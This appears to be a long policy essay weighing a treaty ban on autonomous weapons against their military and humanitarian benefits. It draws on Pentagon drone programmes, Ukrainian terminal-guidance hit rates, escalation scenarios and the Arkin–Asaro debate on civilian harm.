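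Much of the software that armies are buying for this purpose handles movement and coordination. The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, for example, is meant to let one operator command a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles, according to a Pentagon statement reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026). Drones in a swarm also coordinate with one another. They can spread out to search an area, for example, or arrive from several sides at once, while a human still chooses the targets. The swarm would need the kind of autonomy that a ban would prohibit only if its software also divided up targets that it had found by itself.

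### Cheap mass and the Replicator programme

The economic case for using large numbers of weapons is that they can cost more to stop than to build. If a drone costs $100,000 and the interceptor that destroys it costs $1 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. The defender can also run out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of drones. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists imposing this unfavourable exchange on an adversary among the aims of Replicator, a Pentagon programme that began in August 2023. The programme also aimed to spread American forces over many inexpensive systems, so that an enemy could not cripple them by destroying a few ships, and to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

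Cheap drones need not be autonomous, however. The Pentagon took the idea of using them in large numbers from Ukraine, which by some estimates was using up to 10,000 a month, most of them flown by people. Through its Drone Dominance programme, the Pentagon plans to spend $1 billion on more than 200,000 small attack drones by 2027, or under $5,000 each, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Picks 25 Vendors for Drone Dominance Phase I*. At that price an army may run short of trained operators before it runs short of drones. The Congressional Research Service lists as an open question how many personnel thousands of unmanned systems would need.

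Quantity can arguably also make up for unreliability. Stuart Russell observed that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army, since it can send three. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. This is reassuring if failed weapons simply miss, but if they hit the wrong target, sending three creates a 49% chance of at least one wrongful strike.

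The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems (cheap enough to lose) by August 2025. The Congressional Research Service, citing a former defence official, noted that only hundreds had been fielded by then. MeriTalk reported that month that officials stressed that thousands more were on contract. The purchases included the Switchblade 600 loitering munition and Anduril's Altius-600.

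Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025) summarised a Wall Street Journal report on what had gone wrong. In exercises, the software often failed to identify targets or coordinate fleets. A Pentagon analysis found that many of the systems would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed satellite navigation and communications. The Switchblade cost about $100,000, much more than the small drones used in Ukraine. The Pentagon also had trouble buying software that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack, which Responsible Statecraft considered fundamental to the programme's success.

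None of these problems arose because a human had to approve attacks, so in 2025 a ban would have removed little that the programme could do. That may soon change, because software is improving quickly and money is no longer the obvious obstacle. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Pentagon had moved the whole portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, under Special Operations Command. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the group started with $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The Pentagon then asked for about 240 times as much for the following year. Members of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) said at a hearing in March that the Pentagon had given DAWG the larger one-way attack drones and left the small ones to Drone Dominance.

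In July 2026 the Pentagon brought DAWG under a new portfolio office for unmanned systems, and in October it folded the group into a task force within Special Operations Command. Congress had not approved the money by then, according to *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group* (UA.News). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the work to lead to a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, which also needs approval from Congress. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

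Deliveries have also grown. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reported that the portfolio office sent American forces in the Middle East more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 unmanned vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems in 2026. Over nine-tenths of these items were for stopping drones. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* put the department's investment in unmanned systems over the past year at more than $6 billion. The word "autonomous" appears throughout these announcements but often means only that a vehicle can steer itself, so the announcements are poor evidence of how many weapons choose their own targets.

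### Weapons that need no operators

Russell's main objection to autonomous weapons is that they need so few people to operate them. In his essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he imagines an armed quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, which a factory could mass-produce cheaply. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and because none would need supervision, their owner could release them all at once. Russell calls this a scalable weapon of mass destruction, because an attacker could choose to kill ten people or a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold like the first use of a nuclear weapon.

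Russell also thinks such weapons would be more tempting than nuclear ones, because they could select victims, such as all the males of a certain age in a city or the members of an ethnic group, and would leave the buildings standing. In his scenario, a few people could carry out a massacre on a scale that now requires many willing participants, some of whom may refuse, desert or talk.

At the 10-second approval time used above, one person would need almost four months without sleep to approve a million attacks. A state with thousands of obedient operators could do it much faster, so a rule requiring approval would restrain a small group more than a large army.

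Russell describes the scenario as speculative. A container of drones would still have to get near a city, and the drones would have to find people who had gone indoors. Defences against small drones are also multiplying, as the American deliveries show. Nasu and Korpela would also argue that the law already forbids weapons designed to exterminate a group, so a treaty aimed at such uses would add nothing. That reply seems weak to me as policy, because Russell worries about who could obtain the weapons, and a ban on massacres doesn't limit production.

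A harder objection is that the groups he fears would not obey a treaty. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told NPR that individuals, criminals and other non-state groups can already buy or make some autonomous weapons (WUWM, *Killer robots*). A ban could not stop someone from converting a few commercial drones into weapons. It could plausibly do more to prevent the production of a million of them, because that would require factories and customers, most likely armies.

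Russell's argument does not require a ban on all autonomous weapons. In 2019 he took part in a private meeting where supporters and opponents of a ban considered a minimum weight and explosive charge for autonomous weapons, modelled on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Such a rule would prohibit swarms of tiny anti-personnel drones but let the major powers continue with autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell thought it better than nothing, though he expected manufacturers to keep pushing against the limit and a black market to appear. The rule would address most of the danger he describes of mass killing by small groups.

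### Escalation before anyone can intervene

Opposing sides' automatic weapons might also start or widen a war by reacting to each other. Russell says a false alarm could lead to real, automated retaliation, and that military planners take this possibility seriously.

Suppose two rivals on either side of a strait 100 km wide have each authorised their coastal batteries to fire back automatically at any battery that fires on them. A radar on one side produces a false track, much as the Patriot's did in 2003, and the nearest battery launches at the supposed source. The other side's radars detect this real launch and its batteries fire back as intended, so from then on both sides are responding to real attacks. A missile travelling at 900 metres per second crosses the strait in under two minutes, so both governments might learn of the error only after people had died on both sides.

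This sequence occurs only if retaliation is automatic. A system that only intercepts incoming missiles would waste an interceptor on a false track, and the other side would lose nothing. Such a system might even calm a crisis, since a captain who trusts the ship's last-minute defences has less reason to fire first. The danger returns if the system can also shoot at crewed aircraft. A Patriot battery killed an American pilot from its own coalition because of a false track, and the same error over a disputed border could have killed a rival's pilot.

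This danger is inferred from single failures like the one in 2003, not from a recorded exchange between two automatic forces. People have also brought countries close to war by mistake, and the crew of the Vincennes killed far more people than both Patriot shootings together. But automation removes the delay in which somebody can telephone the other side. It seems reasonable to keep that delay for any decision to strike an opponent's territory or forces, since waiting a few minutes in those cases rarely affects whether one's own ship survives.

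### Which benefits need unspecified targets or attacks on people

Intercepting missiles requires a machine to select targets that no human has specified, because nobody knows in advance which missiles will come. It does not require the machine to attack people. The same is true of defence against drones, which are slower than missiles but may come in numbers too large for the available operators to handle. A well-worded treaty exemption would preserve these defences, which are the strongest part of the case against a ban.

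A rule could allow automatic fire at missiles but require human approval to fire at crewed aircraft. Aircraft usually give a defender more time than low-flying missiles do, and shooting one down by mistake kills somebody. The rule would protect people only if the software could tell aircraft from missiles. In both Patriot shootdowns, the system either classified the aircraft as a missile or fired at a missile that was not there. Commanders would also need to keep friendly aircraft out of the area or switch off the automatic mode when few missiles are likely.

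The argument from speed is much weaker for attacks on enemy forces. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to say that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", though a spokesperson said that a human remains in the loop for critical decisions. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same story. A mobile missile launcher may drive away while an officer considers whether to hit it. But the attacker usually loses only an opportunity and can try again, whereas a ship that waits too long to defend itself may sink. When the opportunity does matter, the target is typically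 a launcher, a radar or a tank, which the ICRC's proposal would still let a machine attack.

Large numbers of weapons need to select targets autonomously only when they must search for them. A person can assign the targets beforehand when they are airfields, depots or other places already on a map. Autonomous drones could find and attack vehicles scattered behind enemy lines at a scale that operators could not match, at least without many reliable radio links, and a blanket ban would give up that capability.

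Speed helps least in attacks on people. A soldier running across a kilometre of open ground at three metres per second takes more than five minutes, long enough for a sentry to look and for an officer to order fire on the whole assault. But with thousands of cheap drones that hunted individual soldiers, very few operators could exhaust an enemy's infantry, and an army that renounced such drones would lose this advantage. Russell fears these weapons most, since a drone that can find soldiers without help could be set to find other people.

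## Strikes when the radio link is jammed

Most small attack drones in Ukraine fail to hit anything, often because jamming cuts off the pilot before impact. Users and sellers of software that can finish the flight alone say it has raised the success rate several times over. No other claimed military benefit of autonomy is better supported by data, and losing it would have badly hurt Ukraine. Whether a ban would prohibit this software depends mainly on whether a person or the software picks the target.

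### How jamming defeats a pilot

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video from its camera. Radio carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the video back. A jammer drowns out both signals by broadcasting strong noise on the same frequencies.

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, describes Russian jamming in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from CSIS, a Washington research centre. Portable jammers protect the 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, while larger ones disrupt communications over a much wider area. Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and even a working link may have a delay of two or three seconds, which makes a moving vehicle hard to hit.

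Suppose a jammer blocks the radio link within 250 metres of a truck, and a drone approaches at 20 metres per second. The pilot loses the video feed 12.5 seconds before impact. If the truck is moving at 10 metres per second, it travels 125 metres in that time, and a drone that flies straight on will probably miss.

With terminal guidance, the pilot finds a truck from outside the jammed area and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the truck in the camera's image and steers the drone towards it, so the drone no longer needs a radio signal that could be jammed. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the software flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres, and only after a human has selected the target (*Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*).

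NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration that journalists watched outside Kyiv. A pilot from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, flying a drone that carried no explosive, picked out an old car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road. A red flash confirmed that the drone had locked on. The pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

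### The estimate of 70 to 80%

In March 2025 the CSIS report put the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20% for ordinary drones and around 70 to 80% for drones with autonomous navigation. Both figures come from Bondar's interviews with dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. People from several military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct.

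That makes it unlikely that a single company invented them. But the interviewees may have been repeating a figure already circulating among them, and some had guidance systems to sell. The report gives no count of flights and doesn't compare similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the software.

If each drone has the same chance *p* of hitting its target, an army needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. The last column of the table assumes the attempts are independent, which is optimistic when one jammer can defeat every drone in a group.

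| Type of strike | Success rate | Drones per hit, on average | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low estimate | 10% | 10 | 22 |
| Ordinary, high estimate | 20% | 5 | 11 |
| Skilled pilot, low estimate | 30% | 3.3 | 7 |
| Skilled pilot, high estimate | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| Guided, low estimate | 70% | 1.4 | 2 |
| Guided, high estimate | 80% | 1.25 | 2 |

So guidance reduces the average number of drones per hit from between five and ten to about 1.3. The report itself gives "one or two" drones per target with guidance and "eight or nine" without it. Needing eight or nine implies a success rate of 11 to 12.5%, near the bottom of the range for ordinary strikes. But the report also says that guidance makes success three to four times more likely, which is true only if the starting rate is near 20%. From 10%, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold.

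The table's rates for skilled pilots come from another part of the same report. Skilled pilots gain much less from the software than beginners do, saving roughly one or two drones per hit. Soldiers can learn the guided mode in half an hour to a day. For an army short of trained people, making beginners more effective this quickly may be as valuable as the resistance to jamming.

According to CSIS, a guided drone will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at a weak point, so it may disable the tank without destroying it. And if crews counted only the flights on which they locked on to a target, they left out every drone lost on the way.

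Even a much lower success rate would justify the cost of guidance, though. The Fourth Law's module costs about $50 to $100. If a drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. With a $100 module and a 75% success rate, the cost per hit falls to $800. If the true rate is only 40%, each hit costs $1,500, less than half as much as without guidance.

### Doubts in 2025 and evidence from 2026

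Many people who flew these drones in 2025 were unimpressed. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, and said it coped badly with vehicles on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commanded a drone unit near Kharkiv, found the software most useful when the target was already on fire. He said that trees confused it and that it could mistake shiny puddles for vehicles.

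The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale by early June that year. It described footage of a Russian Lancet munition that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer also described drones losing moving targets. Ukraine bought nearly two million drones in 2024, but only about 10,000 of them (0.5 per cent) definitely had AI guidance.

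Some of this poor reputation came from bad products. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that interest collapsed in mid-2024 after another firm sold cheap kits without any training. Soldiers also found that the software worked best on flat, open ground. A crew attacking trucks on an open road might well have hit 75% of them while Volkov's unit struggled among the trees. The CSIS range therefore looks more like what a well-configured system could do in good conditions than an average for the whole front.

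A Ukrainian defence ministry trial in September 2026 provides firmer evidence. According to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, seven manufacturers each had up to three attempts. A drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it after the pilot had let go of the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers achieved the two hits needed to pass.

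A company with a true hit rate of 75% would pass such a test 84% of the time, so one would expect about six passes in seven. A company with a hit rate of 15% would pass only 6% of the time. The trial involved at most 21 flights, too few to distinguish a hit rate of 75% from 60% or 90%, and the published account does not mention jamming, trees or decoys. The results do rebut the complaint that guided drones could not hit moving vehicles, at least on a test range.

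The ministry also said that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of 2026. It gave no starting number, and hits would rise if more crews had the equipment, even if accuracy stayed the same.

The clearest sign of how widely AI guidance is used is the Hornet, an American-made loitering munition with a range of over 200 km. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine used that many against targets inside Russia in three months, or about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Ukraine is known to have bought about the same number of drones with AI guidance in all of 2024. The Hornet figures come from a single unnamed defence source, who gave no hit rate. They make it hard to argue that the technology is still experimental, but they don't confirm the 70 to 80% hit rate.

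### What machine selection adds

Terminal guidance helps only if the radio link lasts until the pilot has seen the target. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of one Ukrainian drone company told reporters in 2024 that Russia often placed its jammers along the front line instead of beside the target, which made it hard to keep a connection after launch. Some drones can hold a steady course through a jammed area and return control to the pilot on the far side. If the link never comes back, the drone must either abort the strike or find a target on its own.

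A rough calculation separates the two gains. Suppose a guided drone hits 80% of the targets selected for it, and software alone finds a suitable target 70% of the time. If jammers are close to the target, perhaps 90% of drones still have a link when the target comes into view. If only humans select targets, 72% of flights end in a hit, and letting the software select when the link is lost raises this to about 78%. If jammers cover the whole approach and only 40% of drones still have a link, the figures are 32% and about 66%.

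The inputs to this calculation are invented, but the pattern should hold generally. Machine selection adds a great deal where pilots lose their connection before they see a target, but little where they can keep it until then. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will end human targeting completely. Heavier jamming would strengthen those incentives. The calculation leaves out flights on which the software picks the wrong target, and such a mistake may do more harm than a miss.

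Nobody has published a reliable hit rate for drones that choose their own targets. The best-documented example is Russia's V2U, which searches for vehicles, infrastructure and signs of human activity. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) gives the lack of communications equipment in later V2Us as the main evidence of their autonomy. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems through which an operator could have controlled them. Those recovered in October and November had no means of outside communication, so nobody could have chosen their targets or called them back after launch.

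The earlier evidence is weaker. In May 2025 a group of seven V2Us reportedly left a planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. Bondar treats this as a case of the group selecting its targets autonomously. But the drones recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones matching that description each day that spring, in what appeared to be tests.

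Ukraine may have been the first to attack with drones that had no connection to an operator. A Ukrainian drone engineer said that ten such quadcopters attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Crews who later flew over the area found that the drones had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck. If each of those hits took one drone, the success rate was three in ten, about the same as a skilled pilot's. The evidence is limited to one person's account of one attack.

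It is also unclear whether an operator or the drone picks the Hornet's targets. Janes, the defence publisher that reported the 10,000 launches, describes the Hornet's system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Experts quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said Ukrainian drones use AI to select and recognise targets in almost every published long-range strike on Russian logistics. An operator may guide a drone to an area, and if contact then fails, the drone searches for the target itself. The experts also warned that a drone flying 200 km alone could make an error and endanger civilians or friendly troops. Ukraine therefore probably already uses some machine selection, but the share of Hornet strikes that depend on it is unknown.

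In an intermediate arrangement, software marks possible targets on the screen and the pilot confirms one. CSIS found that recognition software worked from about a kilometre away in combat and could help tired operators see through camouflage. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is an illusion because operators come under pressure to defer to the AI. This objection is serious when the software proposes the target, but much weaker when the pilot finds the target first and the software only follows it.

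Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, argues that Ukraine cannot refuse to let AI make decisions if Russia does not. He told NPR that machines decide in microseconds, while human control takes "minutes, hours and sometimes days". The longer delays come from planning and chains of command, which an army can shorten without removing the pilot. In his company's demonstration, the pilot picked the car in moments. Under jamming, the pilot's problem is usually the connection, and Azhnyuk's drones solve much of that problem while a human still chooses the target.

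### Cable instead of radio

Another way to defeat jamming is to run a thin fibre-optic cable from the drone to the pilot. The cable unwinds in flight and carries the commands and video, so jamming doesn't affect them. The pilot can watch the target until impact and steer the drone away if a civilian appears. With terminal guidance, the pilot can't do this if jamming cuts the link after the drone has locked on.

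Russia began using fibre-optic drones in 2024 and relied on them to retake most of the ground Ukraine had captured in Russia's Kursk region. Both armies then used more of them while waiting for machine vision to improve. In 2025 Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre-optic drones had proved far more effective than AI targeting.

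The cable adds weight, which leaves less capacity for explosives and drains the battery sooner, and the drone can fly no further than the cable reaches. Bondar compares this with the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone whose terminal guidance gives it similar resistance to jamming without those drawbacks. The first Molniya could fly 30 to 40 km, and a later model up to 80 km. No practical cable would let a Hornet hit a target 200 km away.

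The Molniya's software is very simple. Once the operator locks on to a target, the drone follows it as a moving object that stands out from its background, without recognising whether it is a tank or a tractor. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with 400 of the much more expensive Lancet. Terminal guidance can evidently be cheap and widespread without being able to choose targets.

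Drones can strike fixed targets far behind the front without a cable or machine selection of targets. One operator of Ukraine's Lyutyi drone, which has attacked Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that the mission plan is 15 to 20 pages long and covers the target and the mission minute by minute. Humans choose the refinery long before launch, and software helps the drone reach it when satellite navigation fails.

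### What each rule would have cost Ukraine

A blanket ban based on paragraph 25, the definition that states accepted in September 2026, would have let Ukraine keep terminal guidance, because the definition does not cover drones that follow a target picked by a human. The improvement in hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, whatever its exact size, would have remained. Ukraine would also have kept its fibre-optic drones and its planned strikes on refineries. Only a ban on AI guidance itself would have sent crews back to using five or ten drones per hit, and the main proposals in Geneva do not include one.

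The same ban would have forbidden Ukraine to let Hornets search for their own targets. That might be a substantial loss, given how many Hornets Ukraine launches and how far they fly beyond reliable radio contact. Nobody can estimate the loss without knowing how many strikes used machine selection and how often those strikes hit.

The ICRC's proposal would have restricted Ukraine less. Hornets could still have selected tanks, military radars and air defence launchers by themselves, but not ordinary trucks or people. The restriction on trucks would hurt Ukraine most, because trucks carry much of an army's supplies. Pilots could still attack them wherever the radio link lasted long enough to select one. The reported attack near Bakhmut would have been unlawful under either rule, since the drones apparently attacked anyone they detected.

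Both rules would also have prohibited Russia from using the V2U as it does now, but this would have helped Ukraine only if Russia had joined and complied. Non-binding guidelines, or reliance on existing law, would not have required either side to give up a weapon.

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires humans to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media, although the country has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. If crews follow the prohibition, a treaty banning machines from selecting targets would take away little that they use today. The accounts of long-range strikes raise some doubt about how strictly crews follow it.

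Ukraine has not opposed a treaty either. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), drawing on The Guardian, lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one at the review conference in November 2026. That could mean anything from active support to willingness to talk. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five votes against it as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Ukraine was not one of them, but that doesn't show whether it voted in favour or abstained.

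Ukraine's position still counts against the claim that a country fighting for survival could not accept limits. Few states have a stronger reason to want autonomous weapons, yet Ukraine's government has not joined the five in rejecting negotiations. President Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI as well as people may be making battlefield decisions as early as 2027, according to РБК-Украина's *Год до войны без людей?*. He gave this as a reason to end the war before then.

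## Civilian harm and the delegation of killing

The losses considered so far would fall on armed forces. Some opponents of a ban also think it would lead to more civilian deaths, because machines might eventually obey the law of war better than frightened or angry soldiers do. There is hardly any evidence yet on whether they would. Many supporters reply that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it makes fewer mistakes. This objection does not depend on such evidence, but it is much more convincing for some targets than for others.

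### Arkin's argument

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that autonomous weapons could behave more ethically than human soldiers. He starts with a 2006 Army survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so as those with low levels. In the same survey, 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents.

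Arkin attributes much of this to fear, anger, the desire for revenge and the strain of combat. Self-protection also matters. A soldier who sees a figure in a doorway holding something long may shoot before finding out what it is, because waiting could be fatal. A machine can move closer for a better look or hold its fire until the figure shoots, since the army loses only equipment if the machine is destroyed.

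He also thinks robots could carry better sensors and combine information faster. They need not ignore evidence that contradicts expectations, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988. They could also record crimes by the soldiers working beside them, which might deter such crimes.

If an autonomous weapon performs better than soldiers would in the same situation, fewer civilians will die, even if it is imperfect, and there may even be a moral duty to use it. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin pointed out that Human Rights Watch had recognised a similar duty to use precision-guided bombs in cities. He thought it contradictory for the organisation to demand a ban on autonomous weapons before researchers had found out whether they would protect civilians better.

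Arkin was a more hesitant opponent of a ban than this suggests. He supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards, and he expected success to come "not soon and not easily". He also wanted to confine the weapons to narrow missions, and later gave the examples of clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. All of these involve attacking people. An exemption for missiles, radars and tanks would preserve many of the military benefits of autonomy, but not these missions. If Arkin is right about them, even a narrow ban on anti-personnel weapons could lead to more deaths.

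### What the evidence would have to show

The Army survey is weak support for this argument. Its measure of mistreatment covers blows and damaged property, not unlawful killing, and relies on what soldiers were willing to admit. The survey also contains nothing about machines. Arkin had tested his prototype only in simulation. Its main component was an "ethical governor", software that would check each proposed attack against coded legal rules and block any they prohibited. The governor depended on accurate information about who was a combatant, and Arkin listed identifying combatants among the problems still unsolved.

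A proper test would show soldiers and software the same scenes, with the same sensors and time to decide, and count the mistakes of each. No army appears to have published results from such a test. The Ukrainian defence ministry's trial in September 2026 measured whether drones could hit a moving vehicle that a pilot had already picked, so it did not test whether software can identify civilians.

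Combat does provide some evidence about how well machines recognise objects. According to McAuliffe, Russia and Ukraine have both deployed drones that use AI to recognise targets, so older doubts about machine vision should be treated cautiously. In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow said a weapon would have to distinguish a person with an assault rifle from one with a folded umbrella. Current software may well be able to do that at short range and in good light.

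Sparrow's other examples are harder. In some countries many men carry rifles as a matter of honour without fighting for anyone, and a decommissioned tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. A sharper image does not help much, because the object really is a rifle or a tank. The software would need to take account of local customs and the course of the war. That may be possible, but a high score on an object recognition test would not show that the software can do it.

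Even a good score for recognising combatants could mislead. Suppose software correctly identifies 95% of combatants and mistakes only 1% of civilians for combatants, and the weapon attacks everyone the software identifies as a combatant. The table shows the result for 1,000 people in each of three places.

| Combatants among 1,000 people | Combatants attacked | Civilians attacked | Civilians as a share of those attacked |
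|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| 20 | 19 | about 10 | 34% |

The same software would do little harm to civilians on a battlefield that most of them had left, but in a town a third of its victims would be civilians. Soldiers with the same error rates would do as much harm, so this is an argument about where an army may use such weapons, whether software or soldiers make the decisions.

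Arkin's comparison also leaves out the number of attacks. Suppose soldiers wrongly hit civilians in 4% of attacks and machines do so in 2%. If the machines are cheap enough for an army to carry out three times as many attacks, the number of wrongful strikes still rises by half.

### Software that can block an attack

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks Arkin is wrong to compare an autonomous machine with an unaided soldier. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argues that software which could distinguish civilians better than soldiers do should advise the soldiers, who would gain its accuracy and still make the decision. The additional civilian deaths under a ban would therefore be the difference between those caused by soldiers using the software and those caused by autonomous weapons. That difference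 is likely to be much smaller than the one Arkin has in mind.

Most of the advantages on Arkin's list remain after this change. Better sensors and faster analysis can inform a human decision. A robot can record war crimes without being armed. A remote pilot has no need to shoot first in self-defence, because the enemy can't easily shoot the pilot.

But people can ignore advice, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Software with the power to block a launch might have saved the airliner. None of the main proposals for a ban would prohibit such software, because they concern weapons that can attack without a human, and a veto only prevents attacks.

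Requiring both the human and the software to agree could be safer than relying on either. If each would wrongly approve an attack on 5% of the civilians they see, and their mistakes are independent, both would approve only 0.25%. In practice the share would be higher, because smoke or a bad camera angle would mislead both at once, and operators would come to trust the software, as Patriot crews did. Still, if the software works the same way with or without the human, the pair cannot attack a civilian whom the software alone would have spared. But an army would miss more real targets, and Arkin himself expected that armed forces might be reluctant to let a robot refuse an order.

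This solution fails when there is no time to ask a human or no working radio link. An army without autonomous weapons may then use something cruder. If jamming stops its piloted drones from reaching tanks on a road, it may shell the road, which could be more dangerous to people living beside it than an autonomous drone that attacks only tanks. Automatic interceptors also protect civilians when rockets are heading for a city. These are the best humanitarian arguments against a blanket ban. Both cases involve machines that attack military objects, and the ICRC's proposal would allow both.

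### Soldiers who are wounded or want to surrender

The law protects civilians, and it also protects soldiers who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they are wounded or surrendering. In an NPR report republished by WGCU, Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, warned that autonomous weapons may be unable to tell these soldiers from those still fighting. She said that, judging by current technology, the weapons do not understand contextual signals as a human does, and the risk of misidentifying a target is extremely high.

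In a 2011 speech quoted by Asaro, Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, accepted that someone could program a robot to be more cautious and ethical on the battlefield than a human, but he worried that it might be impossible to make such a system reliable under those conditions. Arkin also listed recognizing people who are *hors de combat* among the "profound technological challenges". The two sides differ mainly about how likely engineers are to solve the problem and what armies may do in the meantime.

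Software can probably recognise some surrenders, such as a man with his hands up, because existing AI models can describe what people in a photograph are doing. It is much harder to tell whether a man lying in a ditch is unconscious or taking aim, or to decide what to do when one member of a group waves a white cloth and another keeps shooting. And if drones always spared anyone with raised hands, soldiers would soon learn to fake surrender until the drone had passed.

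Human Rights Watch argues in *Making the Case* (2016) that judging someone's intentions depends on subtle clues such as tone of voice and facial expression, which humans understand because they can identify with other humans. This is a good argument against replacing a soldier at a checkpoint, but a weaker one against replacing a drone pilot, who hears no voices, or an artillery crew 20 km away, who may see nobody.

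Arkin's proposed missions are mostly of the first kind. A soldier clearing a room sees the people in it at close range and needs to notice at once if one of them surrenders. Barriers keep civilians away from a guarded perimeter, but someone walking towards it at night could be a soldier coming to defect, so the machine would still have to recognise surrender.

### Whether removing emotion protects civilians

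Human Rights Watch accepts that fear and anger can lead soldiers to attack civilians, but it thinks compassion and a natural reluctance to kill prevent many more deaths. Unlike robots, soldiers may also turn against a leader who orders them to fire on their own people.

Both sides use research on soldiers who do not fire. Arkin cites a Second World War study that found only 15% of 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had the chance. He treats this as a limitation of human soldiers, while Human Rights Watch cites similar findings as evidence of a valuable restraint. Historians have since disputed the wartime figures, which makes them a poor basis for either conclusion.

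*Crimes of dispassion* objects more broadly to the idea that unemotional killing is more humane. It argues that autonomous weapons would dehumanise their users as well as their targets, because official authorisation and routine make killing easier, and the technology strengthens the effect of both.

Arkin's list of reasons why people kill civilians includes revenge and recklessness, but also ethnic cleansing, collective punishment and the belief that killing civilians will help to win the war. Governments and commanders can act on the last three as a matter of policy, without anger. Arkin says that nobody should build such thinking into a robot. But a robot built without it could still carry out an order to massacre civilians unless it had an ethical governor to block the order, and a government planning a massacre would be unlikely to install one.

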